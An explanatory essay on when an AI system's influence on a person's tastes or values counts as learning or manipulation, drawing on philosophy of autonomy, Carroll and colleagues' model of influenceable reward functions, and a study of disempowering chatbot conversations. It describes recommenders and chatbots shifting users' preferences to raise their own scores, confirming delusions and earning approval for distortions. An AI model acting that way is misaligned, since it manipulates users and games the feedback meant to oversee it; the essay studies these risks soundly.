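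Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. People's tastes change anyway, so Carroll and colleagues prefer to compare the listener with how she would have developed without the service rather than with how she started. But even a perfect forecast of that development wouldn't show whether the service harmed her, because she is worse off by her old taste and better off by her new one.

### Why later approval doesn't settle it

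Asking the listener whether she is glad about the change is not a reliable way to tell learning from manipulation. She may well say yes, because she now believes that short songs are better and judges her year of short songs by that new standard.

Jon Elster discusses a similar problem in *Sour grapes* (2016), a reissue of his 1983 book. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying preferences, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. If the service removed long pieces from its catalogue and the listener came to find them dull, her contentment wouldn't justify removing them either.

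Simply choosing something can also make people like it more. Kanwal and Tran review research on this effect, which is most common when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A listener who doesn't much care what she hears on the train might pick a short song and then prefer short songs partly because she picked one.

Bruckner, however, argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and proposes identifying the good ones by how the person appraises them. For example, a singer who loses her high notes might come to love lower songs and, on reflection, be glad she does.

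But her appraisal could come from the same source as the preference. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) argues that approving of one's own desires can't guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination or manipulation may have produced the approval too. He instead calls values authentic only if they have a history free of coercion and manipulation. This rightly shifts attention to how the values arose, but it can't help define manipulation because it already uses the term.

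The listener's earlier judgement isn't decisive either. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes transformative experiences, which teach people something they could learn in no other way and can also change what they care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. A smaller example, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is tasting durian, a fruit that people say smells like dead rats. People can't learn from such reports how it will taste to them or whether they will like it. Similarly, someone who has never been able to follow a symphony doesn't fully know what she is turning down.

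People sometimes pursue values they can't yet appreciate, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration and considers rational. A man who finds jazz boring may suspect that he is missing something and keep going to concerts, hoping to hear it. His present taste can't fully justify the effort, but he dimly senses that jazz has value, and that gives him what Callard calls a proleptic reason to try. The listener had no such reason, because she never set out to like short songs.

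### Judging how the change came about

John Christman proposes asking whether a person would accept how a desire developed, rather than whether she likes the result. Mele (1993) quotes his three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

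Someone could apply Christman's test to the listener by showing her the service's records. She might say, "If I'd known it was waiting until I was tired, I would have turned it off." Her new taste would then fail the test, even if she still enjoys the songs. According to *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012), considering a person's history was a crucial advance on the theories of Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, which start from people's attitudes toward their own desires.

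*Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) concedes two remaining problems. What a person would have said can depend on accidents, such as her mood that day. People can also value a result while rejecting the method that produced it. Christman's example is someone who loves playing the piano but hates how a bad-tempered old teacher taught him. It would be odd to conclude that his love of the piano isn't really his own.

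A service could also change the listener's view of which methods are acceptable. This is harder, because it would have to alter her ideas about fair treatment as well as her taste in music. She can guard against it by imagining that the same method had given someone else a taste she dislikes. If she objects to the method only in that case, her approval probably comes from liking the result.

Nora Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges a change's legitimacy by how it happens, regardless of whether the new values are good. Three of her characters come to love jazz. Daniel teaches himself by listening attentively for weeks. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Finley gets hooked on jazz videos that a recommender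 system supplies.

Ammann tentatively proposes that the legitimacy of a change depends on how far people direct it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult made that very difficult for Elsa. Finley and the music listener fall in between. This standard would rule out some changes that seem good, such as making everyone peaceful instantly at the press of a button. Ammann accepts losing them because she thinks the dangers of abandoning legitimacy are worse.

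Developers face the same question when people's moral judgements change between one round of ratings and the next. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests reweighting the ratings if the change is legitimate and using training methods that tolerate noise if it is random. But developers can't tell which it is from the ratings alone, because they would also need to know why people changed their minds.

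### Scoring a change of taste

*Choosing for Changing Selves I* illustrates the underlying puzzle with the decision to become a parent. If having a child will change someone's values, it is unclear whether they should base the decision on their current values, their later values or something else.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned this puzzle into a formal model. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed function to score everything a system does. In their model, the person's scoring function can change, and the system's actions can change it:

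probability of the next situation and state of mind = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

total score = Σ R_θ(s, a, s′), added up over all the steps

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action, and θ is the person's state of mind, including her tastes; s′ and θ′ are the situation and state of mind at the next step. R_θ is the score that someone in state θ gives to a step. Calculating the total requires choosing which θ to use for the scoring.

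Suppose that the music listener would give these scores:

| | Her taste stays the same | The service changes her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by her present taste | 6 | 3 |
| Scored by the changed taste | 2 | 9 |

If we judge by her present taste, the service should leave her taste alone, because she scores the music she would get that way at 6 and the alternative at 3. But she would end up scoring her music at 9 if the service changed her taste and at 6 if it didn't, so judging by her final taste favors the change.

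The service could instead score each month by her taste at the time. Suppose the change takes four months, and she scores each of those at 3 and every later month at 9. Over ten months, changing her earns 66 points and leaving her alone earns 60. A service that looked only five months ahead would leave her alone, since changing her would earn 21 points instead of 30. But looking less far ahead isn't always safer, because something like clickbait gets attention immediately and loses people's trust later.

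Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a serious problem with each. The table shows how each standard applies to the listener, assuming that her taste wouldn't have changed without the service.

| Whose judgement counts | What the service should do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the start | Leave her alone | Prevents growth |
| Her taste at the end | Change her | Allows any change that she ends up approving |
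| Her taste at each moment | Change her, if it looks far enough ahead | Makes an unwelcome change worthwhile if it pays off later |
| Her taste in the next moment only | Leave her alone | Ignores later harm and makes the service less capable |
| The taste she would have developed without the service | Leave her alone | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
| Her taste at each moment, without altering how it develops | Leave her alone | May allow the service to do almost nothing |
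| One taste chosen as correct | Depends on the taste | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every taste she could come to have | Leave her alone | One objection can block any change |

Always judging by her present taste would stop the service from teaching her to enjoy symphonies if she scored them low at the start. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* makes the same objection to anchoring people to their current values. Judging by her present taste can also preserve earlier manipulation. If the service first recorded her taste after she had been manipulated into preferring short songs, it would treat that preference as her original taste and steer her back whenever she strayed from it.

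Judging by someone's first values doesn't always protect those values either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to become a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

The last standard in the table accepts a change only if it is at least as good as the service doing nothing, judged by every taste the listener could come to have. The short songs fail because they are worse by her present taste. If the changed future had scored 7 by that taste, the change would have passed, with 7 against 6 by her present taste and 9 against 2 by her changed one. This standard is a good way to identify safe improvements, but it would forbid many valuable changes that people appreciate only afterwards.

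The four scores also leave out how the listener changed. A year of learning to hear how the parts of a Bach fugue fit together could produce exactly the same scores as the year of short songs. Carroll and colleagues accept that the mathematics alone may not identify the right standard, and they suggest that future models could include people's ratings of the change itself. The listener might then rate a change through lessons highly and a change through late-night songs badly, so the calculation would take Christman's question into account.

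### What chatbot users approve of

Carroll and colleagues think that training language models on people's ratings is similar to judging answers by the standard people end up with, because an answer may already have changed the person who rates it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper calls a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such distortions. One version of Claude filtered the conversations, and another rated those that remained on a four-level scale from none to severe.

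| Distortion | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Of value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

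These are small shares, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. The problem was much more common in some subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

To see whether users objected, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those with signs that reality distortion had happened. Conversations with signs that people had made value judgements or taken actions untrue to their own values got a lower share than average.

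This last contrast is less informative than it looks, because the researchers identified both kinds of distortion partly by how users reacted. The signs of distorted actions included regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message the chatbot had written for them. The signs of distorted beliefs included enthusiasm, such as a user thanking the chatbot for opening their eyes. Regretful users are almost certain to give low ratings, and enthusiastic users high ones.

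The higher ratings for conversations with distortion potential are better evidence. They suggest that users' ratings aren't a reliable warning of distortion, at least in the short term. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. A further limitation is that another version of Claude classified the conversations. Its labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

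Sharma and colleagues also had a reward model score up to 32 possible answers to each of 360 invented requests that could lead a chatbot to take over someone's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. So training on these scores wouldn't remove the problem, though it wouldn't necessarily make it worse.

The study found no sign in its main sample that chatbots had distorted users' value judgements, which are the closest match to the music listener's case. This is weak evidence of safety, because the method could detect a distortion only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and people who had fully adopted the chatbot's standard would have nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful, since people reasonably defer to doctors too.

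### Five tests

If neither earlier nor later approval is decisive, people need other evidence about a change. Five questions seem usable in practice.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Could the person inspect the reasons for the change and how the system brought it about? | Necessary |
| Can she stop and go back? | Necessary |
| Does the system avoid being rewarded for the change itself? | Helpful |
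| Does an outside check favour the new concept? | Helpful |
| Does she have access to other sources? | Helpful |

For an influence to count as learning, the person must be able to inspect it, because an influence that works only while she doesn't understand it can't be giving her good reasons. The reasons needn't be in words. AlphaZero gave the grandmasters only positions and moves, but they could study those. When a music service shapes a listener's taste, she would need to be able to compare the songs and find out how the service chose them. The service that quietly arranged symphonies by difficulty could pass this test, since she could look at the plan and still benefit from it. Disclosure alone isn't enough, however. Warning people about slanted writing assistants did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

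Going back means that she can stop the process, return to what she used before and compare. It can't mean restoring her old mind, since nobody can unlearn how to read. Without this option, she can't act on anything that inspection reveals. Turning a system off may not be enough. X users, for example, kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to after turning it off. The music service should therefore keep a copy of her recommendations from before the change. The one exception is a person who knowingly gives up the option in advance, for example by joining a strict month-long course.

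The nagging service could pass both of these tests, since the listener can see what it is doing and can cancel her subscription, so the question about rewards is useful here. If the service earns more when she gives in, its messages deserve suspicion. But a reward for changing people doesn't prove manipulation, because an advertiser who profits from changing someone's mind may still be telling the truth. And a chatbot can copy guilt trips without being rewarded for them. Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding results they can check independently. For example, a chess tutor rewarded when its pupils beat other people gains from changing how they think only if the change helps them win.

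An outside check is the best evidence that a new concept works, as survival records were for the pathologists. If the concept fails a good check, the person who adopted it hasn't improved, however openly she acquired it. But learning can't require such a check, because people learn about music, which has none. A check also doesn't show how she acquired the concept, since a cult could use drugs and threats to teach its members correct arithmetic.

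Other sources help people notice mistakes, especially when there is no outside check. A child in a village with one honest teacher can still learn without them, but a system that cuts people off from alternatives, as Elsa's cult might, gives them good reason to distrust it. A second chatbot may add little, because language models tend to give similar answers. The listener would probably learn more from a friend who still loves long pieces and can tell her what to listen for.
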